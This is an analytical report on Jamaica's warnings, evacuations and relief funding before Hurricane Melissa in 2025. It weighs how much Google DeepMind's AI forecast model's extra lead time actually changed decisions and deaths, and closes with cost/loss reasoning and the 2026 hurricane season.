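At 4 p.m. Jamaican time on 23 October, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast a Category 4 hurricane off Jamaica's southwestern end. The island had already been under a hurricane watch for eleven hours. Its hospitals cut back to emergency work that day, and the Red Cross received money for relief supplies. The government first ordered people to leave home about three days later.

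Times in the table below are measured back from landfall at 12:25 p.m. on Tuesday 28 October. Most come from *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #1* (2025), by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), and *Hurricane Melissa Information Note No. 5* (2025), by the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency (CDEMA). CDEMA is a regional body that passes on reports from national disaster offices, including Jamaica's ODPEM.

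| Local time | Hours before landfall | Decision | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 21 Oct, by 11 a.m. | 169 | Tropical storm watch | Meteorological Service bulletin |
| Thu 23 Oct, 5 a.m. | 127 | Hurricane watch and tropical storm warning | Meteorological Service bulletin |
| Thu 23 Oct, 10 a.m. | 122 | Health ministry opens its emergency centre; hospitals go to emergency services only that day | Hurricane watch |
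| Fri 24 Oct | 84 to 108 | Prime minister declares the whole island a threatened area | Possible impact of Melissa |
| Fri 24 Oct, 2 p.m. | 94 | Nearly all health centres close | Hurricane watch |
| Fri 24 Oct, 8 p.m. | 88 | Hurricane warning | Meteorological Service bulletin |
| Sat 25 Oct, 9 a.m. | 75 | National emergency centre goes to its highest level | The declaration, and a forecast of rapid strengthening |
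| By Sun 26 Oct | At least 36 | Both international airports closed | Hurricane warning |
| Sun 26 Oct, after 2 p.m. | 36 to 46 | Compulsory evacuation of seven places | ODPEM's advice |

These figures measure the time left before landfall, but damaging weather began on Saturday night. Anyone who needed dry roads or a calm sea had about two and a half days less than that.

### A watch and a warning issued early

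ODPEM had followed the weather system since 16 October, five days before it was named. Its acting director general, Richard Thompson, said in Caribbean National Weekly's *Jamaica under Hurricane Watch as Tropical Storm Melissa nears* that the agency had put parish disaster coordinators on standby over the weekend. On Tuesday 21 October, the environment minister, Matthew Samuda, told Parliament that the island's 881 shelters would open as needed, according to The Gleaner's *High alert for ‘Melissa’* (2025). ODPEM activated the national response plan the same day. NHC was then forecasting only a Category 1 hurricane, so these first preparations did not depend on a forecast of an exceptional storm.

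The Meteorological Service issued a hurricane watch in its 5 a.m. bulletin on Thursday, as reported in the Jamaica Observer's *#EyeOnMelissa* (2025), and a hurricane warning on Friday evening. By the Service's definitions, a watch means hurricane conditions within 48 hours and a warning means them within 36. Melissa's centre arrived 127 hours after the watch and 88 hours after the warning.

The difference arose mainly because the storm moved slowly. Mühr, Sperka and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Hurricane MELISSA* that it covered 1,150 km in the 162 hours before it reached Jamaica, an average of 7 km/h. Forecasters had expected it much sooner. On 22 October CDEMA (2025) told governments that tropical storm conditions could begin in Jamaica late on the 23rd or on the 24th. On Monday the 27th, hurricane-force winds had still not arrived, and CDEMA expected them that night.

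If a model had predicted the storm's speed perfectly and the Meteorological Service had applied its definitions literally, the Service would have issued the watch on Saturday night and the warning on Sunday morning. Notice of a possible hurricane would have been more than two days shorter. The long notice was therefore partly the result of a forecasting error.

The notice before the first damaging weather, though, was not unusual. The watch came two to three days before it, and the warning came about one day before, which is less than the 36 hours NHC aims for. Jamaicans then had more time before the worst of the storm, but they had to use it in rain and rising wind.

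### The emergency centre

Jamaica's National Emergency Operations Centre has three levels of activation. Only ODPEM's staff monitor the threat at Level 1, selected first responders join them at Level 2, and all responders and support agencies join at Level 3, according to ODPEM's *Full Activation of the National Emergency Operation Centre* (2025).

Published reports give different times for the centre's move to Level 3. PAHO gives both 23 October and noon on the 25th in the same report. ODPEM, which runs the centre, told CDEMA that the move happened at 9 a.m. on the 25th, and its account is the most likely to be right. ODPEM also said the move followed the prime minister's declaration of a threatened area the day before, which gave the government emergency powers under the Disaster Risk Management Act.

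The forecast of Melissa's strength also seems to have mattered. The Gleaner's *ODPEM activates full emergency operations as Hurricane Melissa threatens Jamaica* (2025) reports that ODPEM's statement on Saturday afternoon linked full activation to the projection that Melissa would rapidly become a major hurricane. Five hours before the activation, NHC had forecast this rapid strengthening, citing Google's scenarios among its reasons. Of Jamaica's decisions, full activation has the most plausible link to the AI model, but the link was indirect, through NHC's forecast, and the declaration might have led to full activation anyway.

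### Hospitals, airports and utilities

The health ministry began its public advisories early, on 22 October, with messages it had written in advance for a severe storm. The messages covered medicines, safe storage of food and water, and instructions for pregnant women, disabled people and the elderly. After the hurricane watch, public hospitals discharged non-urgent patients, and by the time of PAHO's report on Monday about 62% of hospital beds nationwide were full. Some wards were still crowded, and the hospital at Savanna-la-Mar, in the parish where Melissa came ashore, had 14 patients more than its capacity.

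Hospitals had several days' notice, which was enough to check their stocks but not to fix every weakness. They had enough food for three to five days and enough blood for three. Fuel reserves for generators ranged from 40 days at Mandeville to four at Black River and three at May Pen. PAHO reported that every health facility had a working generator, but it also listed 15 sites with generator problems, from undersized fuel tanks to machines that needed replacing. One health centre was listed as having a "retired generator". At St Ann's Bay Hospital, the digital X-ray machine was not connected to the generator, so it would stop working in a power cut.

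The ministry formally asked PAHO for support on 27 October. It had also drawn up a list of equipment it needed, including a field hospital, generators and vaccine refrigerators. By then the airports had closed, so anything coming by air would arrive only after the storm.

According to LBC, both main airports had shut by Sunday, which fits the transport minister's rule linking closure to the hurricane warning. Because the warning came early, Jamaica lost at least a day and a half of flights before landfall, and about 70 Bahamians had to shelter on the island. Even earlier, by 22 October, the authorities had advised fishers on the offshore cays and banks to return to the mainland.

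Most of the recorded preparation for the power system was for repairing it after the storm. The electricity company, Jamaica Public Service, estimated that 294,000 poles and 108,000 street lights were potentially at risk. CARILEC, the association of Caribbean electric utilities, put suppliers of replacement materials on standby, and by Monday it had 102 utility workers ready to help restore power, according to CDEMA's *Hurricane Melissa Haiti and Jamaica Situation Report No. 1* (2025). Before the storm, CDEMA and the World Food Programme (WFP) also worked to place radios and satellite systems in areas likely to lose contact. Other Starlink satellite units were already in place across the island.

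Melissa disrupted the water supply before it made landfall. By Monday 27 October, heavy rain, debris and muddy water had shut down several supply systems in Portland, Clarendon and Manchester, and some communities in Portland had been without water for two or three days. Affected households had no water to store for the hurricane, and PAHO reported that residents were being advised to collect rainwater. A man preparing for the storm also died after a falling tree trunk struck him on 24 October.

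### The evacuation order

On Saturday morning the local government minister, Desmond McKenzie, said he would recommend compulsory evacuation to the prime minister. He named Rocky Point, Port Royal and Taylor Land among the places where people should not stay, according to The Gleaner's *McKenzie to recommend mandatory evacuations for vulnerable communities* (2025). The declaration of a threatened area had already provided the legal basis for an order. At 2 p.m. on Sunday, officials were still discussing the order, while government transport carried people who had chosen to leave.

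Prime Minister Andrew Holness issued the evacuation order later that day, with immediate effect. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Mandatory Evacuation Order for Specified Vulnerable Communities* (2025) lists seven places: Riverton City, New Haven and Taylor Land in St Andrew; Rocky Point and Portland Cottage in Clarendon; Old Harbour Bay in St Catherine; and Port Royal in Kingston.

ODPEM's press release, *Government Issues Evacuation Orders Under the Disaster Risk Management Act (DRMA)* (2025), is timestamped 7:15 a.m. on Monday, 29 hours before landfall. Some residents knew about the order on Sunday evening because Holness had announced it himself.

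The compulsory evacuation order came at least 70 hours after NHC forecast a Category 4 hurricane near western Jamaica, and 36 to 46 hours before landfall. A government that waited for an ordinary 48-hour watch and then acted promptly would have had about the same amount of time. The order therefore did not take advantage of any extra notice provided by NHC's good long-range forecast.

The government had reasons to wait. The hurricane's expected arrival had been pushed back by days, so people moved on Thursday would have spent five nights in a shelter before it came, and some might have gone home in the meantime. Forecasters also disagreed about which part of the coast was in most danger. But waiting until Sunday meant moving people after the weather had worsened, and several of the places on the list were low-lying coastal communities.

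All seven places lie well east of where Melissa came ashore. The choice matched Sunday's forecast that the highest storm surge (sea water that the wind pushes onto land) was likely near and east of Portland Cottage. By Monday ODPEM expected the greatest surge, up to 14 feet, much further west, around Black River in St Elizabeth. It also expected landfall near the border between St Elizabeth and Westmoreland, close to where the hurricane struck. Evacuations eventually went beyond the original order. PAHO's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #2* (2025) counts 17 evacuated communities by 8 p.m. on Monday.

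The eastern places still faced a serious threat, since the surge is usually worst to the right of a storm's path. But the change in emphasis shows that planners most needed to know where Melissa would go that weekend. A 50-mile shift in the track could decide which fishing village to clear first, while the decision to clear a village hardly depended on whether the storm would be a Category 4 or a Category 5.

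### Who moved and who stayed

At first very few people went to shelters. The first to open, in St Thomas in the east, took in one elderly man who had turned up at the door, Richard Thompson said on Friday, according to ODPEM's *Over 881 Shelters on Standby* (2025). These are the later counts:

| Time of count | Shelters in use | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sun 26 Oct, 2 p.m. | 31 | 218 |
| Sun 26 Oct, 6 p.m. | 79 | 826 |
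| Mon 27 Oct, PAHO's first report | 76 | 972 |
| Wed 29 Oct, the day after landfall | 513 | 7,208 |
| Peak, date not given | Not given | Over 25,000 |
| Tue 11 Nov | 88 | About 1,100 |

The 29 October figures come from PAHO's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #3* (2025), the peak from PAHO's *Donor Alert Jamaica* (2025), and the November count from Our Today's *88 emergency shelters remain open across 9 parishes* (2025). Counts of people are easier to compare than counts of shelters, because agencies used the word "activated" in different ways. ODPEM called all 881 shelters activated on Sunday, when only 31 were open, and a Red Cross timeline lists 268 as active on Monday, far more than PAHO reported.

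The 972 people PAHO counted in shelters on Monday were about one in 2,900 Jamaicans, and less than 4% of the later peak. Four of the 14 parishes had nobody in their shelters. Clarendon had the most people, with 311, followed by St Thomas with 227. More people arrived over the following day, and these figures don't include anyone who moved in with relatives. Even so, most of those who eventually needed a public shelter seem to have gone there very late, or after the storm had damaged their homes.

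The number of people in shelters almost quadrupled on Sunday afternoon. The evacuation order may have contributed, but Holness may have issued it after the 6 p.m. count, and the government was already providing transport. The weather may have had more effect than the order. In The Gleaner (2025), local councillor Winston Maragh said that about 180 people had left Rocky Point and Portland Cottage. Some had been reluctant to leave until conditions worsened. By Monday evening, ODPEM reported that the evacuation of both communities was complete.

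Many Port Royal residents refused to leave, according to WIC News' *Hurricane Melissa strengthens to Category 5, widespread evacuations urged in Jamaica*. Minister McKenzie had warned at Sunday's press conference that "no community in Kingston is immune", according to K24 Digital's *Jamaica braces for devastation as Hurricane Melissa hits Category 5*.

Before the storm, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) predicted in its funding application, *Jamaica* (2025), that people would stay at home unless they saw a clear and imminent threat, because they feared looting. It had seen the same behaviour during Hurricane Beryl in 2024. After Melissa, the IFRC gave fear of looting as one reason why families would return to damaged houses. An extra day of notice does little for people who fear that thieves will target their empty homes. Guarding the evacuated streets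 might help more, and so might a shelter close enough for people to check on their homes.

The slow approach probably made the decision harder. Someone who had heard on Wednesday that the storm could arrive the next day was still waiting on Sunday. The councillor's account suggests that people responded to the sea and wind around them, which gave them much less warning than the forecast had.

### Relief money released on a forecast

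Anticipatory action means releasing relief money or supplies based on a forecast, before a disaster strikes. According to IFRC's later update, *Jamaica* (2025), the Jamaica Red Cross requested funds on 22 October and IFRC approved them the next day, five days before landfall. The grant was 80,000 Swiss francs, about 16 million Jamaican dollars.

The application relied on NHC's forecast cone of 22 October and a Jamaican government bulletin from the previous morning. It said Melissa was expected to reach Jamaica from the 24th and might become a Category 1 or 2 hurricane over the weekend. The grant included 56,250 francs for work before impact. The plan was to supply 250 households, or 750 people, with shelter, hygiene and cleaning kits, 500 tarpaulins and 750 blankets. The rest was for the early response and overheads. IFRC estimated that 165,000 people were at risk, so the grant was about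 half a franc per person.

By the evening of 22 October NHC was already forecasting Category 4, and on the 23rd it raised the expected winds again. An earlier forecast had brought the grant forward, but IFRC did not increase it in response to these stronger forecasts. It raised the grant to one million francs only after landfall.

The forecast of the storm's path also affected where the supplies went. The application targeted eight parishes along the south and east of the island, from St Elizabeth round to Portland. PAHO's *Situation Report 3 Jamaica* (2025) later listed the six most affected parishes, and only two of them, Manchester and St Elizabeth, were among the eight. According to an IFRC timeline, the Red Cross had finished placing supplies by 24 October, before the forecasts had settled on the west. Moving early left it less able to adjust as the forecast track changed. By landfall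 day, relief agencies had set up storage in Black River and Montego Bay, both in the west, but CDEMA's *Hurricane Melissa Haiti and Jamaica Situation Report No. 2* (2025) does not give the quantities.

Accounts of how many people received Red Cross supplies in time also differ. A later IFRC article reports more than 300 people and five institutions. The IFRC's regional director, Pace, told the Jamaica Observer (2025) that around 1,000 families received supplies before Melissa hit. That is four times the number of households in the plan, and Pace may have been counting supplies from other sources. The lower figure is closer to what the forecast-based grant could pay for. Pace also praised the government for "really clear messages" telling people to leave.

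United Nations money went to Haiti and Cuba rather than Jamaica. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, released US$4 million for Haiti within hours from its Central Emergency Response Fund, according to its *How acting early helped people prepare for Hurricane Melissa*. The money paid for evacuations, cash transfers, shelters, and water and sanitation kits for more than 100,000 people. Similar measures in Cuba supported 170,000 people. In both countries, the UN and its partners had agreed in advance which forecast conditions would release the money. WFP used US$2 million in prearranged money from the same fund for its part of the work in Haiti, according to its *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Haiti*.

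In Jamaica, the UN and regional agencies mostly placed communications equipment and prepared staff and goods to send later. WFP's supply-chain specialist would fly in once the airports reopened, and UNICEF planned to send school kits from Panama after the storm. In Haiti, by contrast, WFP had already placed more than 800 tonnes of food, enough for 86,000 people for two weeks (UN News, 2025).

UN Jamaica announced US$4 million for Jamaica from the same UN fund, but that money was to scale up relief after the hurricane. Haiti was a reasonable place to act early, since Melissa's rain had killed people there before the storm reached Jamaica. The contrast between the two countries shows how much early funding depends on arrangements made beforehand. The forecasts for Jamaica were good enough to justify releasing money by 23 October, but the only dated grant made with that urgency was about US$100,000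 from the Red Cross.

### Which forecasts officials used

The Jamaican public and disaster agencies got their forecasts from the Meteorological Service of Jamaica, which depended heavily on NHC. The timing of the storm positions in official updates shows this. The Service's 5 a.m. bulletin on 23 October gave the storm's position at 4 a.m., its 2 p.m. bulletin gave the position at 1 p.m., and a briefing from the Office of the Prime Minister used the position at 10 a.m. NHC publishes advisories at all three hours. The Service could add local judgement and decide what to put under warning, but it based its forecasts on NHC's analysis.

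The evacuation order came about in the same way, with Holness acting on ODPEM's advice. The Gleaner (2025) reported the order together with the Meteorological Service's forecast of a direct hit on Monday night or Tuesday morning, with winds of 145 mph and a storm surge of 9 to 13 feet. The Red Cross used NHC's forecast cone directly.

Forecasts could be out of date by the time they reached officials. CDEMA's note for Sunday evening gave Melissa's current strength as Category 4, but it also included an analysis by the Caribbean Institute for Meteorology and Hydrology, which forecast that the storm would become a major hurricane "by Sunday" and reach Jamaica within 60 to 72 hours. Landfall was about 41 hours away. An official who relied on that analysis was using a forecast about a day old, a delay as long as the extra lead time Google says its model provides.

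No published record shows that ODPEM, the Meteorological Service or the prime minister's office used the Google model directly, though they could have, since its forecasts were on the public Weather Lab site. The model influenced Jamaica's decisions indirectly, through NHC's forecasts. It is impossible to tell from the public documents how much any one decision would have changed without it.

Planners using the model directly would have received both an earlier warning and a misleading forecast. Mühr and colleagues report that on 21 October the model gave a 50 to 60% chance that Melissa would become a Category 5 hurricane. NHC's official forecast that day was for Category 1. Seeing those odds, a planner in Kingston might have started an evacuation sooner. But on the 22nd the model wrongly forecast a turn towards Hispaniola, which might have led the same planner to stop.

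Google presents Jamaica's response as a success for early warning. *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, published on 19 May 2026, says that NHC, supported by Google DeepMind's model, physics-based models and live observations, gave the Meteorological Service "unprecedented lead time", which allowed officials to coordinate evacuations effectively. The article quotes Evan Thompson, who heads the Service, as saying that "early evacuation and better preparation" reduce harm, which saves lives and livelihoods.

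Thompson knows the Jamaican warning system better than almost anyone, and the general point is sound. But Google chose and shortened the quotation, which contains no dates or numbers and no mention of the AI model, so it cannot show that people left earlier because of the model. The dates of the decisions support Thompson better on preparation than on evacuation. Hospitals and the Red Cross had acted five days before landfall, but evacuation became compulsory less than two days before.

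## What the extra time changed in Jamaica

Hurricane Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused US$8.8 billion of damage, about 41% of the country's gross domestic product. These are NHC's figures, as reported by The Watchers. UN Jamaica's *One year after Hurricane Melissa, needs in western Jamaica remain immense* (2026) gives the same death toll but cites damage estimates of more than $12 billion. The higher figure may include lost business as well as damaged property.

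Google and others say that earlier warning reduced the harm. How much it could have done so depends first on the type of harm. Five days' notice gives people time to leave their houses, which can prevent deaths and injuries, but not enough time to rebuild those houses to withstand the storm.

### How people died

Jamaica's death toll rose slowly, partly because blocked roads and dead phone lines cut off much of the west. By 29 October, the day after landfall, CDEMA and ODPEM had reported at least three deaths, according to OCHA. The toll was 28 by 2 November, Mühr and colleagues report, and later reached 45. Melissa also killed 43 people in Haiti, four in the Dominican Republic and one in Cuba. Two more people died in Florida when an aircraft supporting the relief effort crashed.

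Little public information is available about what caused the deaths in Jamaica. At least two people died in Black River, on the southwestern coast, where their bodies were found in the water. PAHO's *Situation Report 1 Jamaica* (2025) records one death before the storm, from injuries suffered while preparing for it. The floods also led to an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that people catch from contaminated water.

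NHC separates direct deaths, which the storm's forces cause (such as by drowning or flying debris), from indirect ones, such as accidents during the clean-up. Reinhart counts 123 direct deaths in the Atlantic for the 2025 season. The other storms in that summary account for 29 deaths, so nearly all of the 93 deaths from Melissa in the Caribbean were probably direct. If so, wind and water killed most of the 45 Jamaicans, and many of them could in principle have survived somewhere safer.

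### What no warning could have saved

Most of the financial losses were to property that could not be moved. In Black River, the wind destroyed up to 90% of the roofs, including the hospital's, according to Mühr and colleagues. They also note that Jamaica's weakest buildings are in the far west, close to where the strongest winds came ashore. About 77% of electricity customers had no power the next morning, and 134 roads were still blocked on 30 October. Knock Patrick, in the hills of Manchester, received 817 mm of rain.

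Another day of notice would not have prevented the long hotel closures that followed the storm. *Jamaica struggles to recover a year after Hurricane Melissa hit* (Myers, 2026) reports that about 20 hotels were still closed almost a year later, and that high deductibles and slow insurance settlements had left businesses short of cash.

The extra time could have protected what was inside the buildings, because patients, vaccines, boats, vehicles and business records can be moved before a roof fails. Hospitals, for example, discharged non-urgent patients, so fewer people were in the wards that the storm tore open.

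### Money that came after the storm

Jamaica had bought financial protection that would pay out only after a storm. CCRIF, the Caribbean's shared disaster insurer, uses a computer model to estimate the government's losses from each storm and pays if the estimate passes an agreed threshold. CCRIF's *Final Event Briefing* (2025), dated nine days after landfall, sets the payment for wind and storm surge at US$70,803,832. The government also had a World Bank catastrophe bond, under which investors give up their money if a storm meets set conditions. Allianz Commercial (2025) expected the bond and the CCRIF policies to pay nearly $250 million in total.

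That is less than 3% of the $8.8 billion, but about 2,500 times the Red Cross grant released before landfall. Both schemes pay out based on the actual storm, so a better forecast doesn't change the amount or the date. The UN's US$4 million for Jamaica came four weeks after landfall. Supplies followed the same pattern. The Red Cross planned to place 500 tarpaulins before Melissa, and the UN's migration agency handed out more than 14,000 after it.

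### Who says that earlier warning saved lives

Google made the strongest claim about the extra time in an interview on its blog. Ferran Alet, one of the model's developers, said that "the additional day of warning" had given Jamaican officials the chance to make "life-saving emergency preparations" (Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*). Alet did not name the preparations or say which day was the additional one. An earlier post by Google (2026) says only that "every hour of warning counts".

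On 28 September 2026 the technology site Gizmodo gave the model one of its annual science prizes. Dvorsky (2026) lists ten winners in *The Winners of the 2026 Gizmodo Science Fair*. In *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*, Lapointe (2026) writes that the award was for "a highly accurate AI weather model" that "gives forecasters an extra day of warning".

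Lapointe also writes that the model allowed NHC to predict Melissa's intensification and landfall "with about 80% confidence five days in advance". The 80% figure came from Google's model, and NHC's official forecast included no such probability. The article later correctly describes the *Nature* result as "an extra day's worth of predictive accuracy" on average, though its headline uses a looser measure.

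Scientists outside Google have made a more modest claim. NSF NCAR's *Science in the Spotlight* (2025), a notice for a public talk at the US atmospheric research centre, puts deaths across the region at close to 100 and says "the toll would likely be higher" if the storm "had not been well forecasted". Kate Musgrave, who helped to evaluate the Google model, was talking about the future when she said in Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that, as coastal populations grow, "we need more and more time to get people out of the way".

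NSF NCAR's statement is easy to accept because it compares the actual forecast of Melissa with a bad one, and a Category 5 hurricane that surprised Jamaica would surely have killed more people. Alet's statement is much narrower because it attributes the benefit to one day of warning and, by implication, to one model. For that to be right, the better model must have improved the official forecast, the improved forecast must have led to an earlier national warning or decision, and that must have made somebody safer.

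### Would the official forecast have been worse without the Google model?

The extra day doesn't necessarily apply to Melissa, because it is an average over many storms and is measured against other individual models, not NHC's official forecast.

A rough estimate of what the model added to that forecast is possible from NHC's season figures. Over 2023–25, the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the consensus models, Cangialosi and colleagues report. In 2025 alone they beat the TVCA consensus at every lead time and HCCA up to four days ahead. Something seems to have helped the forecasters that year, and the Google model is the obvious candidate. Suppose that without it they would have done only as well as a consensus. The gain in lead time, measured in the same way as Google's extra day, would then be:

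| Official Atlantic track forecast, 2025 | Gain if NHC had otherwise matched HCCA | Gain if NHC had otherwise matched TVCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two days ahead | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| Three days ahead | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Four days ahead | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| Five days ahead | None (HCCA was better) | 10 hours |

So the official forecast may have gained a few hours, or at most a little over half a day. This estimate rests on a single season. It could be too high, because it attributes every improvement to Google's model, including those from the forecasters' own judgement and ECMWF's AI model. It could be too low if either consensus already used the Google model in 2025.

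For Melissa itself, the other guidance on the forecasters' screens gives a second way to guess:

| Forecast issued (UTC) | Official forecast | Other guidance at that hour | Probable forecast without the Google model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct, 15:00 | 105 knots, track slightly east of ECMWF's average | Most models drifted north-northwest; regional models showed fast strengthening | Same strength, slightly better track |
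| 23 Oct, 21:00 | 125 knots near western Jamaica | ECMWF's track was close to Google's and HAFS had moved the other way; some regional models were stronger than 125 knots | Category 4, perhaps with the track further east |
| 25 Oct, 15:00 | 135 knots, moving west at first | ECMWF's AI model also went west; its physics model and HAFS headed towards Jamaica | Earlier arrival, perhaps a lower peak |
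| 25 Oct, 21:00 | 140 knots, Category 5 | An eye was forming, and HAFS-A reached Category 5 | Category 5, at that hour or a few hours later |

The right-hand column is my judgement, and another reader of the same discussions could fill it in differently. I think the 23 October forecast, the most useful one for Jamaica, would still have been for a Category 4 hurricane, because regional physics models already supported it.

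The Google model stood out more in the odds it gave for Category 5. None of the models that Mühr and colleagues plotted for midday on 23 October showed the storm reaching that strength by the 29th. According to ECMWF's newsletter, some scenarios in its physics ensemble showed rapid intensification between the 23rd and the 25th, but its AI ensemble missed it completely. Without Google's scenarios, forecasters would have had less reason to think that a Category 4 forecast might be too low. But they did not forecast Category 5 until the 25th, when they had other evidence as well.

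More careful reading would not remove some limits of this exercise. NHC's forecasters explain their reasons but not how much weight each one carried. Each forecast also starts from the one before it, so removing the Google model on 22 October would have changed every later forecast too. A proper test would need forecasters to work through the storm again without the model, but they already know the storm's path.

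### From the forecast to a decision in Kingston

Google's account fits the dates worst at the next step, an earlier national warning. Jamaica's hurricane watch came before NHC's Category 4 forecast of 23 October. In the day before the watch, the Google model's average track had been turning towards Hispaniola, which was a reason to worry less about Jamaica.

ECMWF's physics-based long-range forecasts gave the first sign of a possible storm. On 13 October, two weeks before landfall, they showed a 10–20% chance of a tropical cyclone in the western Caribbean in the week of the 27th, compared with the 2–5% that is normal for the season.

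The decision most likely to have been made earlier because of the extra time was the full activation of the emergency centre on 25 October. It probably helped, but that is far from enough to estimate how many lives it saved. The compulsory evacuation had the most direct bearing on deaths, but it was ordered so late that an ordinary two-day forecast would have given enough notice.

### When a forecast is good enough to act on

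Economists have a simple model for this kind of decision. Acting costs C. If nobody acts and the storm comes, the loss is L. With a probability p of the storm, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so acting pays when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Alet and colleagues use the same ratio, C/L, to test the model's economic value. The three cases below use invented amounts for a planner who sees an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall five days ahead.

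| Measure | C | L | C/L | Act at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a clinic's vaccines inland | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2% | Yes |
| Bus a low-lying village to shelters | $200,000 | $2 million | 10% | Yes |
| Close a port for five days | $9 million | $10 million | 90% | No |

Planners should move the vaccines long before anyone is sure the storm will hit. Evacuating the village is also worthwhile, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.8 × $2 million = $1.6 million, eight times the cost of the buses. The port should stay open for now, because the expected loss of $8 million is less than the $9 million that closing would cost. Two days before landfall, closing will cost perhaps $3.6 million, or 36% of the potential loss, and will be worthwhile if the probability is still 80%. Waiting can be sensible when a measure is expensive, gets cheaper with time and can still be finished before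 the storm.

If the island has an 80% chance of being hit, any one village has a smaller chance. Mühr and colleagues estimate that Melissa's hurricane-force winds near its peak reached only 20 to 30 nautical miles from the centre, much less than an average five-day track error. SPARK Lab NYC's *Report Melissa 2025* estimates that about 1.17 million people in Jamaica experienced hurricane-force winds and 76,000, less than 3% of the population, experienced Category 5 winds. If the invented village has a one in four chance of being badly hit when a Category 5 storm crosses Jamaica, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. Sending the buses is still worthwhile, though by a smaller margin, but officials have to be willing to defend a decision that will prove unnecessary four times out of five.

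In a Category 5 wind, protective measures often prevent only part of the loss, but the basic model assumes they prevent all of it. If shutters cost $500 and would prevent only $300 of damage to a house that will lose its roof anyway, they are not worth fitting even when the storm is certain. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability p times the loss avoided exceeds the cost C, and for much of the $8.8 billion in damage, the avoidable loss was close to zero.

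The same reasoning shows who gains from an extra day. Suppose that an older model gives the probabilities in the second column, and a newer one gives each of them a day sooner (these numbers are invented too):

| Days before landfall | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 99% |

A planner who needs 75% certainty before acting gains a full day, acting five days ahead with the newer model instead of four with the older one. A planner who needs only 10% acts five days ahead with either model. A planner who waits for 100% gains nothing, because both models reach it only when the storm arrives, and by then the roads are flooded.

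Jamaica seems to have set a high threshold for ordering an evacuation. That may have been reasonable while the forecast track was still shifting along the coast, but it meant that earlier evidence of a very strong hurricane changed little.

### Lead time, evacuation and deaths

Extra warning time saves lives only if people need it to evacuate. A large American coastal city with 35 hours of traffic to clear needs the second and third days of notice, and Musgrave's argument about growing coastal populations applies fully there. A Jamaican village that can evacuate in a few hours with some buses benefits much less from a fifth day. Local practice can also matter more than an extra day of notice, because American local authorities differ by more than a day in when they issue evacuation warnings.

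Cuba is the most useful comparison, because the same storm reached it a day later.

| | Jamaica | Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at landfall | 185 mph (Category 5) | 115 mph (Category 3) |
| People in hurricane-force winds | 1.17 million | 1.53 million |
| People moved | 972 in shelters the day before landfall; over 25,000 at the later peak | More than 735,000 evacuated |
| Deaths | 45 | 1 |

WMO's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands* links Cuba's low death toll to its evacuation. It reported no deaths there, though NHC later counted one. The evacuation very probably saved lives, but Cuba also faced weaker wind. The force of wind rises with the square of its speed, so the wind pushed about 2.6 times as hard at the Jamaican landfall as at the Cuban one. The figures for people moved are not directly comparable either, because Jamaica's leave out everyone who went to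 stay with relatives. Even allowing for that, the gap in people moved is very large. Forecasts cannot explain much of it, because both governments had access to NHC's advisories and Google's public website.

In Haiti, UN agencies released money before the storm, and 43 people still died in the floods. The money may still have helped, since nobody knows how many would have died without it. The number of deaths alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how good the preparations were.

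Jamaicans compare Melissa with Gilbert, which struck in September 1988 with winds of 115 knots. Gilbert is usually counted as having killed 45 people in Jamaica, the same number as Melissa. Melissa's winds were 160 knots, and Mühr and colleagues put its damage at 41% of the economy, against 27% for Gilbert. An equal toll from a much stronger storm might mean that Jamaica has become better at protecting people, but the storms' different routes could also have affected the toll. Gilbert crossed the island from end to end, while Melissa crossed the west in about five hours and Kingston escaped the worst.

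If forecasting deserves part of the credit for the change since 1988, most of that credit belongs to work done long before Google's model existed. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, NHC has cut the error in its one- to three-day Atlantic track forecasts by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

Hurricane Otis, which hit Acapulco in 2023, is the closest comparison for what Melissa might have done without early warning. Lapointe writes that communities were unprepared for Otis and that it killed dozens of people. Melissa also killed dozens, although it was forecast days ahead. These similar tolls don't show whether the warning saved lives, because Otis struck a large city and the core of Melissa passed over small towns and farmland. A fair comparison would require data on how many people were in the path of each storm's worst winds and water, and how many of them had left.

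## The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

The Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on the evening of 9 October. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the season had ten named storms instead of the usual 14 because of a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic storms. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them major (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). The Google model was therefore tested mostly on Pacific storms in its second season.

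### From 50 scenarios to 1,000

Google raised the number of scenarios for each storm from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. Google DeepMind says the larger set captures "rare but consequential scenarios" such as rapid intensification. Running this many is practical because 64 of Google's chips can produce 1,000 scenarios in about 15 minutes.

Suppose that a town has a 1% chance of hurricane-force winds, and that each scenario is an independent draw with those odds. The chance that none of n scenarios shows the danger is

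chance of missing it = (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none of 50 scenarios shows it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the forecaster sees a risk of zero about three times in five. Otherwise the estimate is at least 2%, because one scenario out of 50 is 2%. With 1,000 scenarios, the chance of missing the event is about 1 in 23,000, and the estimate usually falls between 0.7% and 1.3%.

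Small risks matter to people with a lot to lose, such as a port manager for whom moving equipment is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 1%. If the risk is 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 scenarios would include the event.

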